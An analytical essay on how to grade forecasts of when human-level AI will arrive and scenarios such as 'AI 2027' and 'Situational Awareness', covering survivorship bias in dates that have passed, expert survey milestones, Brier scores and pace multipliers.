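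Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that passes is a miss, no matter how good the forecasts are as a group. Many of the predicted dates have already passed.

### Forty dates for one event

Suppose forty people made forecasts in 2015, each naming a different year from 2020 to 2059, and human-level AI arrives at the turn of 2039 to 2040. Half named an earlier year and half a later one, so the group's median is exactly right. But at the end of 2026, all seven forecasts whose dates have passed are wrong, and just before the event, twenty dates will have passed and all twenty forecasts will be wrong.

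The other 33 forecasts are censored, meaning they can't be judged yet because their dates lie ahead. The seven whose dates have passed came from the people who expected AI soonest, so they are a biased sample of the forty. The record would still be 0 of 7 whether AI arrived in January 2027, 13 years before the group's median forecast, or in January 2100, 60 years after it.

Lerch and colleagues advise selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome. This works when one forecaster predicts many events, but it doesn't help when forty forecasters predict the date of one event, because choosing the forecasts with the earliest dates means choosing the optimists.

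The seven misses are still weak evidence. If each of the forty dates counts as a 1 in 40 chance, the group gave a probability of 33/40, or 82.5%, to AI not arriving by the end of 2026. A sceptic certain that AI would never arrive gave this 100%. The evidence therefore favours the sceptic by 1 to 0.825, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who initially gave the two views equal odds should now give the sceptic's view about 55%.

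The example depends on everyone recognising human-level AI when it arrives, which already looks doubtful. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. If those researchers are right, some predicted dates that critics count as wrong may have been correct.

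### The dates that have passed

Muehlhauser concluded that early AI researchers were too optimistic, especially from 1956 to 1973, but that people exaggerate some of the best-known examples. Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, comes from a passage about the future division of labour. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser isn't sure that Simon meant human-level AI. This context is only a weak defence of Simon, because comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth giving to machines, and he still said that machines would be capable of all of them.

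Another famous failed prediction may never have been made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky had made an optimistic prediction in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

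Many of their colleagues expected a longer wait. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* covers a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, lists 63 answers on when AI would reach the level of an adult human: one for 10 years, 16 for 20 years, 20 for 50 years and 26 for more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three-quarters of the answers had not yet been shown wrong.

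When Grace wrote, a critic could judge only 17 of the 63 answers, and all 17 were wrong. By the end of 2022, the 20 people who had said 50 years were wrong too, but the 26 who had said "more than 50 years" were right, unless AI had already reached adult human level by then. The record went from 0 correct out of 17 to 26 out of 63, though nobody had made a new forecast.

### Armstrong and Sotala's database

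The best-known evidence against arrival dates comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had gathered them from the literature. Of these predictions, 95 included a timeline, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

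Just over a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and that current predictions looked just like failed ones. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

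The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached their prediction. The column's "expert authority" category seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who gave arguments went into the other group. Five people, including Kurzweil and the mathematician I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

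Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by occupation, and this time the groups differed, though they were small. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions, made by removing duplicates, some entries that seemed to come from biased collection, and surveys that had been counted as single predictions. In this version, people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. So the database over-represents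 people with exciting things to say, and their most exciting dates are the first to expire.

The clustering may still reflect a real habit of predicting AI a comfortable distance ahead, whatever the year. If forecasters had instead been converging on a particular year, later predictions would have left less time until AI. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between when people made a prediction and how far ahead they looked (a correlation of 0.13), which is consistent with such a habit. However, most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this is a weak test.

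The strongest criticism of these forecasts doesn't depend on which dates have passed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calculated that the dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even without those beyond 2100. For any set of dates,

mean squared error = variance + (average date − actual date)².

The last term can't be negative, so the root-mean-square error of these predictions will be at least 26 years no matter when AI arrives. This is a good reason to distrust any single date taken from the database, but it doesn't show that the median is wrong. In the example of the forty forecasts, the median is exactly right even though the standard deviation is 11.5 years.

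### Famous failures

Armstrong and colleagues also examined five famous AI predictions, starting with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Its organisers wanted ten people to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal would have seemed the most reliable estimate available, because the organisers had a record of solving hard problems with computers and had divided the work sensibly. But they judge it "very wrong", because all the tasks proved much harder than expected.

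That verdict is stricter than the text justifies. The proposal said that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems in a summer. It gave no date for human-level AI, so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast of when that would arrive. The organisers underestimated the work, but a grader would struggle to say exactly what result would have proved them wrong.

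The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better than the Dartmouth experts. In 1965, he predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and argued that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and context. Armstrong and colleagues find this impressive for an outsider, and say the experts should by all reasonable measures have been more reliable.

Famous cases are a poor sample for comparing experts with outsiders, though, because people remember experts who were spectacularly wrong and outsiders who were surprisingly right. The case studies can show how a sensible plan goes wrong, but not how often. The 1972 poll is a better guide because nobody chose its respondents for being wrong. Its answers also leaned towards optimism, with 37 of the 63 too early, but that is far from the uniform failure the famous cases suggest.

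### Milestones that arrive early

Forecasts of separate milestones can suffer from the opposite bias. Suppose a panel predicts that AI will reach ten milestones in 2030, and AI reaches one a year from 2026 to 2035. The panel has done well, since half the milestones are reached by the end of 2030. But at the end of 2027, AI has reached only two, both early. Someone who grades just those two will think the panel was too cautious, because the late milestones are still missing from the sample.

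AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers provide a real test. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median answers with what had happened by 2023. His table gives these totals:

| Milestone's status when Alexander graded it | Number |
|---|---|
| Reached before its median year | 6 |
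| Reached in its median year | 2 |
| Reached after its median year | 3 |
| Not reached, median year before 2023 | 5 |
| Not reached, median year 2023 or later | 16 |

Of the 11 milestones that AI had reached, six arrived early and three arrived late. Counting the five overdue milestones as late brings the late total to eight. Alexander, who counts six on each side, concludes that the panel had no consistent bias. The grades are partly a matter of judgement. In a second table, Alexander marks two of the early arrivals, speech transcription and building a 3D model from video, as not yet reached.

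Here it makes sense to select milestones by their forecasts, since one panel predicted many of them. Nine milestones had median years up to 2022, and if the panel was calibrated, about half of them should have arrived by their median years. Only one did, a poker program in 2019. Three others were no more than a year late, so allowing a year's grace raises the count from one to four. All six early arrivals were among the 15 milestones with a median of 2026. They were in place by 2023, so the panel was hardly too optimistic on the ten-year questions. A grader will be able to count all 15 fairly when 2026 ends.

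In the 2022 survey, the panel's earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so any milestone that had arrived when Alexander graded the survey in 2023 had to be earlier than predicted. Nine had arrived, which makes the survey appear to have gone much worse.

The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. A calibrated panel would expect only about three such surprises among the 32 milestones, even after all the results were in. Two facts weaken this as evidence of poor forecasting. AI had reached three of the nine, including the poker milestone, before the survey began, so those answers reflect ignorance of what AI could already do rather than poor foresight. Another five arrived together with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years. Because they arrived together, they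 are closer to one bad mistake than to five.

The surveys also cover high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the median year from all four rounds.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
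| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

None of these forecasts has failed, as the earliest date is still 16 years away. The predicted wait shrank by 27 years over eight years, so they also don't fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years off. The later panels evidently thought the earlier ones were too cautious, but they could be wrong, and they consisted largely of different people. The forecasts also depend heavily on the question. When the researchers in the latest round were asked when machines could take over every occupation, their median answer was 2098, 56 years later than their answer about every task.

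### What a grader can mark before AI arrives

Anyone who gives probabilities by date can be roughly graded as the dates pass. AI Impacts lists a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose median forecasts gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. They were not wrong when 2020 passed without it, because they had given that outcome a 90% chance. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, their forecast for 2020 scores 0.01, while a forecast of 90% by that date would have scored 0.81. One question is too little to judge a forecaster by with much confidence, but it already separates confident optimists from cautious ones.

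Graders should use the answers respondents gave. In AI Impacts' surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps involve judgement, so the combined curve's probability for a particular year partly reflects the analysts' choices.

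Questions about intermediate milestones provide evidence sooner. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that the 2023 panel gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing site by 2028. To avoid the milestone bias, a grader should wait until the end of 2028 and then check every milestone the panel expected by then. Even a good score is limited evidence about the arrival date. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that takes only work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. If human-level AI needs a new insight, a forecaster who correctly predicted several years of steady improvement may still be far off about when it arrives.

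How often one person's predicted dates have been wrong is also informative, provided the grader considers how confident each forecast was. A forecaster who moves a date later hasn't necessarily made an error. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without such AI, the first 25% is ruled out and 75% remains. The new median is the year by which half of that remainder, 37.5%, has been added to the first 25%. That makes 62.5% on the original forecast, halfway between the figures for 2034 and 2045. The median should therefore move from 2034 to about 2040, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

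Repeated failures count heavily against a forecaster who keeps postponing a confident date. Suppose someone said in 2010, 2015 and 2020 that there was a 90% chance of human-level AI within five years. The chance of three failures in a row would then be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. For someone who said 10% each time, it would be 0.9³, or 73%, which makes the actual record 729 times as likely under the second set of forecasts. Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because the first forecaster knew about the earlier failures when making each later forecast, and still said 90%. It might not be valid if all three forecasts dated from 2010, since their errors could be correlated.

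I. J. Good is a milder case. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that machines would surpass human intelligence in 1978 and set off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1965 he thought such a machine more likely than not by the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine, including 2004, the end of his last range. He still deserves some credit for revising the 1978 forecast eight years ahead of that date and for giving a wide range.

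Revisions made before any date has passed need more care, because headlines can make them look like failures. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* says that newspapers misreported the revised dates of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. One forecaster's median for AGI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November, and he gave a reason for each change. None of those years has arrived, so he has not missed a date on this question. One of his reasons was that the team had corrected its model, which is a fair reason to trust the model less. A forecaster who hid the correction and kept the date at 2031 would have looked more consistent, but readers would have had less information to judge him by.

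## How whole scenarios of AI progress are graded

*AI 2027* leads up to the arrival of superhuman AI, which nobody can check yet, but it also describes events expected in 2025 and 2026. Graders can already compare those parts with what happened. Grading a story takes more judgement than grading a list of forecasts, because graders first have to decide which sentences are predictions and what would make them true.

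### Turning a story into claims

For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He told her that he had made his best guess at how each year would follow from the one before, but wasn't confident that every detail would happen. He didn't give each sentence a probability, so a grader can't calculate a Brier score or reliably tell the claims he might have bet on from those he included only to make the story work.

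The claims in a scenario also depend on one another. Kokotajlo wrote that the chip shortage would begin to ease in 2024, and it didn't, so any later claim that relied on plentiful chips was unlikely to come true. Marking all such claims wrong counts one mistake several times, but skipping them leaves very few later claims to grade when a scenario fails early. The simplest method is to grade every claim, but then accuracy should fall from year to year even if the author reasoned well.

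A scenario can get events mostly right but their dates wrong. Collier credits Kokotajlo with foreseeing the struggle over American restrictions on chips for China, though Kokotajlo expected it in 2024 and it came in 2022. He also predicted that language models would learn the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a program called Cicero was already playing it well in 2022. A grader who requires the right year would mark both predictions wrong, and one who ignores the year would mark both right, but neither grade would show that the events came earlier than he predicted.

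A predicted event can also come about in a way the author didn't foresee. Kokotajlo correctly expected that AI agents in 2025 would use computers, browse the web and work for long periods. He thought companies would build these agents by training language models on games, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who only wants to know whether agents arrived can mark the prediction right, but it deserves less credit as evidence of how well Kokotajlo understood the technology. He himself calls the part about games "totally wrong".

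### Thirty-five claims from "What 2026 Looks Like"

Spicer graded the chapters for 2022, 2023 and 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He picked out everything he thought could reasonably count as a prediction, including vague lines such as "The hype is building", and graded each one with Arb's rubric.

| Chapter | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
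| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. A reader noticed this and suggested raising the total from 35 to 37, but 35 was correct.

One would expect accuracy to fall as the story moves further from the day Kokotajlo wrote it, though some of this fall could be luck. If the 14 correct claims for 2022 and 2024 had been distributed at random among the 25 claims for those years, 2022 would have received at least seven of them about 11% of the time.

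Spicer found the results impressive because more than half of the claims were completely right, even though Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go. But Spicer spent only about an hour on the grades, less than two minutes per claim, and relied mostly on intuition with an occasional web search. He changed several grades after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Lifland hadn't reviewed every claim carefully and doesn't endorse all the scores.

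The haste shows in Spicer's grading of one of the predictions he admired most, that the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As evidence, he first cited a model that had used 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a fourteenth as many. A reader suggested xAI's Grok-2 instead, at about 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer corrected the source. His grade may have been right from the start, but his original evidence would have supported marking the prediction wrong.

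Another of his favourites was the prediction that no model in 2024 would be substantially bigger than those of the year before. Collier lists the same prediction as one that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024. Both can defend their reading, because Kokotajlo never said how much bigger a model would have to be to count.

Spicer reports a mean correctness of 1.43 out of 2. His table implies 1.34, so perhaps he didn't recalculate one of the two after changing his grades. Both figures are far above the 0.82 that Arb gave Asimov, but Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair. Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo less than three and a half. Over three years, a writer will get a good deal right by describing the present and assuming a few trends continue.

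Arb's rubric also has a smartness score, which is correctness multiplied by difficulty. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. Dividing each person's average smartness by their average correctness gives the average difficulty of their claims, weighted by correctness. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. On Arb's scale, 2 means expert consensus and 3 means speculation in line with a trend, so Kokotajlo's successes were easier on average than Asimov's. All seven of Kokotajlo's wrong claims had a difficulty of at least 3.

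That makes the 54% somewhat less impressive, although Spicer graded difficulty in 2025, so hindsight may have lowered those grades. One of the claims Spicer found most impressive was Kokotajlo's prediction that revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so. Collier says few people were predicting anything like it at the time.

Spicer also tried to automate the work with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025. It listed 29 predictions, of which he accepted 23. He had missed two of these himself, including one in which Kokotajlo had written "I predict". The model also merged separate claims, overlooked several passages and gave a claim about China and Taiwan a deadline of 2030 that isn't in the text. It then graded a prediction for 2030 as though the year had passed.

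Spicer tested the model on the chapters for 2022 and 2023, where he had marked 12 claims right, five partly right and two wrong. On a scale from 0 to 2, its marks for correctness differed from his by 0.75 on average. Marking all 19 claims right without reading them would have given an average difference of only 0.47, so the model's grades were of no use. It had no web search, and its errors seemed to Spicer to come more often from missing facts than from poor reasoning, so a model with search might do much better.

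### Kokotajlo's own review

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that events had followed the story more closely than he had expected. The story described models that write "notes to self" before answering, which later became known as chain of thought, and "bureaucracies" of several models that check one another's work, which resemble today's agent frameworks. He had started from the technology of 2021 and reasoned to the obvious next step, then to the one after that. But he feels he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

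Kokotajlo's largest miss was propaganda. In his scenario, AI-driven persuasion and censorship grow until liberals and conservatives in the West use entirely separate technology by 2026. He says he basically got this wrong, but adds that the effect might be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That could be true of hidden persuasion, but everybody would have noticed if liberals and conservatives had moved to separate internets.

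Kokotajlo was also wrong about chip factories. According to Spicer, seven new ones opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier suggests that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical construction takes. Kokotajlo disagrees, saying that factories are only one case and that he hadn't predicted humanoid robots everywhere or self-driving cars. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. Each of these patterns is based on a handful of claims, but they suggest which parts of the next scenario to doubt.

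Some of the predictions were too cautious. Kokotajlo predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions. His prediction was correct if he meant "at least hundreds of millions", but too low if he meant it as an estimate.

### The pace of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* begins in April 2025 and makes more numerical predictions than the earlier scenario. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its own predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The overall estimate was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

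This method suits a scenario that gets the order of events right but their speed wrong, because it credits the order and measures the speed. The measured speed can also be used to update the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 0.65 times the predicted speed, the 21 months become about 32 and the 33 become about 51, so the period runs from December 2027 to July 2029. The project gives the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029, and then moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

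The single figure depends on the averaging method. Combining categories of predictions gives between 58% and 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Equal weighting raises the result because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%.

| Way of averaging | Pace | When fully automated coding arrives if that pace continues |
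|---|---|---|
| Lowest figure by category | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The same 15 comparisons thus give dates eleven months apart. The authors prefer categories because they are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can learn little about that from the amount itself. This reason is sensible, and using categories gives them the lower grade. Their choice would be even more convincing if they had set the weights before seeing the results.

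### Which forecast to grade

One of the 15 predictions has two very different multipliers because the graph that the authors had shared with readers contained an error. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of coding task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. By early 2026 this time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. It was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the shared graph.

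The 1.04 figure is the right one for judging whether the underlying model was sound, but 0.66 is the right one for grading the forecast published in April 2025, since it uses the line people saw and argued about. A forecaster who can replace a published line with the one he meant to draw gets a second chance that other forecasters don't, even when, as here, the mistake was honest and he reports both results.

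The opposite problem affects AI research and development (R&D) "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of building AI. The multiplier for uplift was 17%, and a writer on the blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure was low mainly because they had overestimated uplift at the starting point. After the forecast was published, METR released a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025.

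An invented example shows how a wrong starting point can produce such a grade. A scenario predicts that uplift will rise by 0.3 over a year, from 1.2 to 1.5, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.25. The final value is only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point, which is 17% of the predicted rise, even though the actual rise of 0.25 is 83% of the predicted rise. Kokotajlo therefore considers the 17% harsh. Forecasters should still lose some credit for being wrong about the present. Uplift also can't be observed directly, so on this prediction the forecasters were comparing their old guess with their new one.

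Other predictions were simpler to compare with what happened. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The company's valuation reached $500 billion by October, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company.

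### Grading one's own story

The AI Futures Project also reviewed the descriptive passages and concluded that most were on pace, but it didn't count them, so there is no hit rate. Some were hardly predictions. For example, a long account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was, as the authors acknowledge, already true when they published it.

The authors graded their own vague claims fairly generously. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. They doubted that agents were used this way much, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because people gave agents more independence. They had also imagined one company three to nine months ahead of the rest, and estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that they hadn't named the leader, and that different companies now seemed to be ahead at different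 things. The same reader would have given them a B or B-minus for the claim that companies update models "frequently", since the scenario doesn't define the word.

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, which helps them interpret a prediction but also makes it easier to excuse a wrong one. A good grade improves the project's reputation, but the project also uses the pace in its own forecasts, so a flattering number would mislead its authors. They published the individual estimates in a spreadsheet, so outsiders who disagree can recalculate the result.

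Outsiders have also checked some predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* examined a prediction for August 2025 about OSWorld, a test of whether AI can operate a computer. The original test had become obsolete, so the check used a newer version that seemed about as difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on it in late September, one month late and three points short of the prediction. A few days later, a system built on GPT-5 that ran ten attempts for each task scored 70%. Progress comfortably exceeded the prediction in October if that result counts as a model's score, and was slightly behind it otherwise. Either grade assumes that the new test is a fair substitute for the original.

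*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent site, uses AI agents to collect evidence every week and shows the counterevidence and the history of each verdict. Its creator manually approves every status change, which at least guards against mistakes like the one o3-mini made with 2030.

### When the pace went up

The 65% estimate lasted only a few months. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used it to project that an "automated coder" would arrive in 2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70 to 90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

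Part of the change was real. Revenue at the leading companies had risen above the scenario's prediction, and Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that valuations, which he had earlier graded at 44% of the predicted pace, were now about on trend. But the set of predictions had also changed. The AI Futures Project removed its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025, left out a Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and split uplift into a public and an internal estimate. The removed predictions included SWE-bench, one of the slowest measures in the first grading.

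Dropping old predictions helps show how far through the scenario the world is today, but a track record should keep misses in the denominator after newer claims come due. The 65% and 70 to 90% figures alone therefore can't show how much progress sped up. To measure that, the project would have to grade the earlier set of predictions against the August data, or apply the August rules to the earlier data.

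The project's biggest error in August was its prediction about how much the public cares about AI. The forecasters had tied the prediction to one survey, which showed no increase. They think AI has clearly become more prominent and wonder whether they should have chosen a better measure. Perhaps they should have, but they were right to still count the prediction as a miss, because nearly everyone whose prediction fails can think of a measure on which it would have succeeded.

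They also call the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In it, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and gives them priority for computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. They say they were basically right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the American leader. An earlier copy of the update put the gap at four months and the later one put it at seven, but both give the same verdict, since "about six months" is loose enough to cover either figure.

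The August update also clarified that the project's dates now assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date won't count as a plain failure. A grader would then have to estimate how long the slowdown lasted and how much it mattered, and the forecasters and their critics would probably disagree.

### "Situational Awareness" and the date of the grade

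Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay is less of a story than the two scenarios. It extends trends in computing power, investment and revenue, and argues that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. At least three outsiders have published broad assessments of it, at different times and with different emphases.

A June 2025 review of Aschenbrenner's essay found that total investment, chip production and electricity use were close to his trends, and that growth in computing power and efficiency roughly matched them. The largest single training jobs were smaller than he had projected, and revenue was several months behind his projections. In March 2026, another grader had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. The grader supplied the instructions and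 the framing. The resulting scorecard at first gave little attention to competition between America and China, which is central to the essay, but the grader added a section on it after a reader complained.

A third scorecard, from mid-2026, rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Its author takes responsibility for the grades and says that Claude substantially assisted with the research and drafting. He also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which few graders do.

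The three scorecards are not fully independent, because the third relies on the first for its verdict on computing power and partly on the second for revenue. A prediction graded "on track" may also still fail, since a trend that is meant to run until 2027 can change before then. The only verdict in the third scorecard that sounds final is on Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. Its author marked this wrong because Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best models. A reader replied that this was a miss but not a clear one, because open models were still far behind and investors evidently expected proprietary models to keep their advantage. The author acknowledges that the claim holds on a narrow reading, since the most advanced models remain proprietary. He graded what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, and he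 admits that the verdict depends on this choice.

The revenue claim shows how much a grade can depend on when it is given. Aschenbrenner made the claim twice in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the essay. In the opening summary, he wrote that AI revenue at companies like Google or Microsoft would "plausibly" reach an annual rate of $100 billion by about 2026. Later, he estimated that one big technology company would reach that rate in mid-2026, "very naively extrapolating" a doubling every six months from $10 billion in early 2025.

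His method supports "by about 2026" better than "mid-2026". At his growth rate, going from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so starting in January 2025 gives September 2026. Starting from the last actual figure in the chapter, OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024, gives December 2026.

In June 2025, the first scorecard's grader could mark the initial step as achieved, because Microsoft had reported AI revenue at an annual rate of $13 billion that January. In March 2026, the second scorecard's grader called revenue the clearest miss, with $60 billion as the best figure. The grader softened the wording after a reader objected that it wasn't yet April and that Aschenbrenner was off by less than a factor of two. If revenue doubled every six months, it would grow from $60 billion in March to $100 billion in August, a month or two late.

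But the $60 billion was a generous count. The third scorecard also cites reports from the spring that put OpenAI at about $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 to 20 billion. From $25 billion, revenue would have to double every six months for another year to reach $100 billion. The scorecard's grader judged revenue to be well behind on any of these counts, but discussed it below the table of eight predictions, which would otherwise have had one more unfavourable verdict.

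A fair grader would have to decide whether the claim means mid-2026 or the end of the year, whether OpenAI and Anthropic count as big technology companies, and whether "plausibly" commits Aschenbrenner to anything. On the strictest reading he made a dated forecast and missed it, but on the loosest he said only that something might happen around 2026, which can hardly be wrong. The middle reading, that he expected one company to reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, seems closest to the text, and a grader who adopts it should wait until January to judge the forecast.

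Other parts of the essay are recommendations. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) rightly examines Aschenbrenner's forecasts separately from his politics. If AI companies ignore his advice to guard their secrets, that doesn't count as a failed prediction. His expectation that the American government will start a formal AI project by 2027 or 2028 is a forecast, but its deadline hasn't passed yet.

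### Without other scenarios from the same years

These gradings can show where a scenario went wrong and in which direction, and readers can use that to adjust the author's next one. But nobody has collected a good set of scenarios from 2021 or 2025 and graded them by the same rules, so the gradings can't show whether the author did better than other informed people would have. For instance, Kokotajlo says he got the "trillions of parameters" in his 2021 story by extrapolating trends from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and others. Anyone who had read and believed that work could have made the same correct predictions.

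A few individual claims in *AI 2027* can be compared with other forecasts. The AI Futures Project mentions a survey in which forecasters predicted AI results for the end of 2025. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the result was 81%, so *AI 2027*'s overestimate of that benchmark looks like a common error. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas *AI 2027* was within about 10% for OpenAI alone. The two revenue measures aren't quite the same, but *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast looks like a real success.

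Comparing whole scenarios would work best on the claims where they disagree. Suppose two scenarios contain 35 claims each, 30 of them shared, and 16 of the shared claims come true. If the first scenario is right on three of the five disputed claims and the second on the other two, their hit rates are 54% and 51%, and there is no reason to prefer either. If the first is right on all five, the rates are 60% and 46%. The difference comes entirely from the disputed claims, which a grader who marks only one scenario cannot identify.

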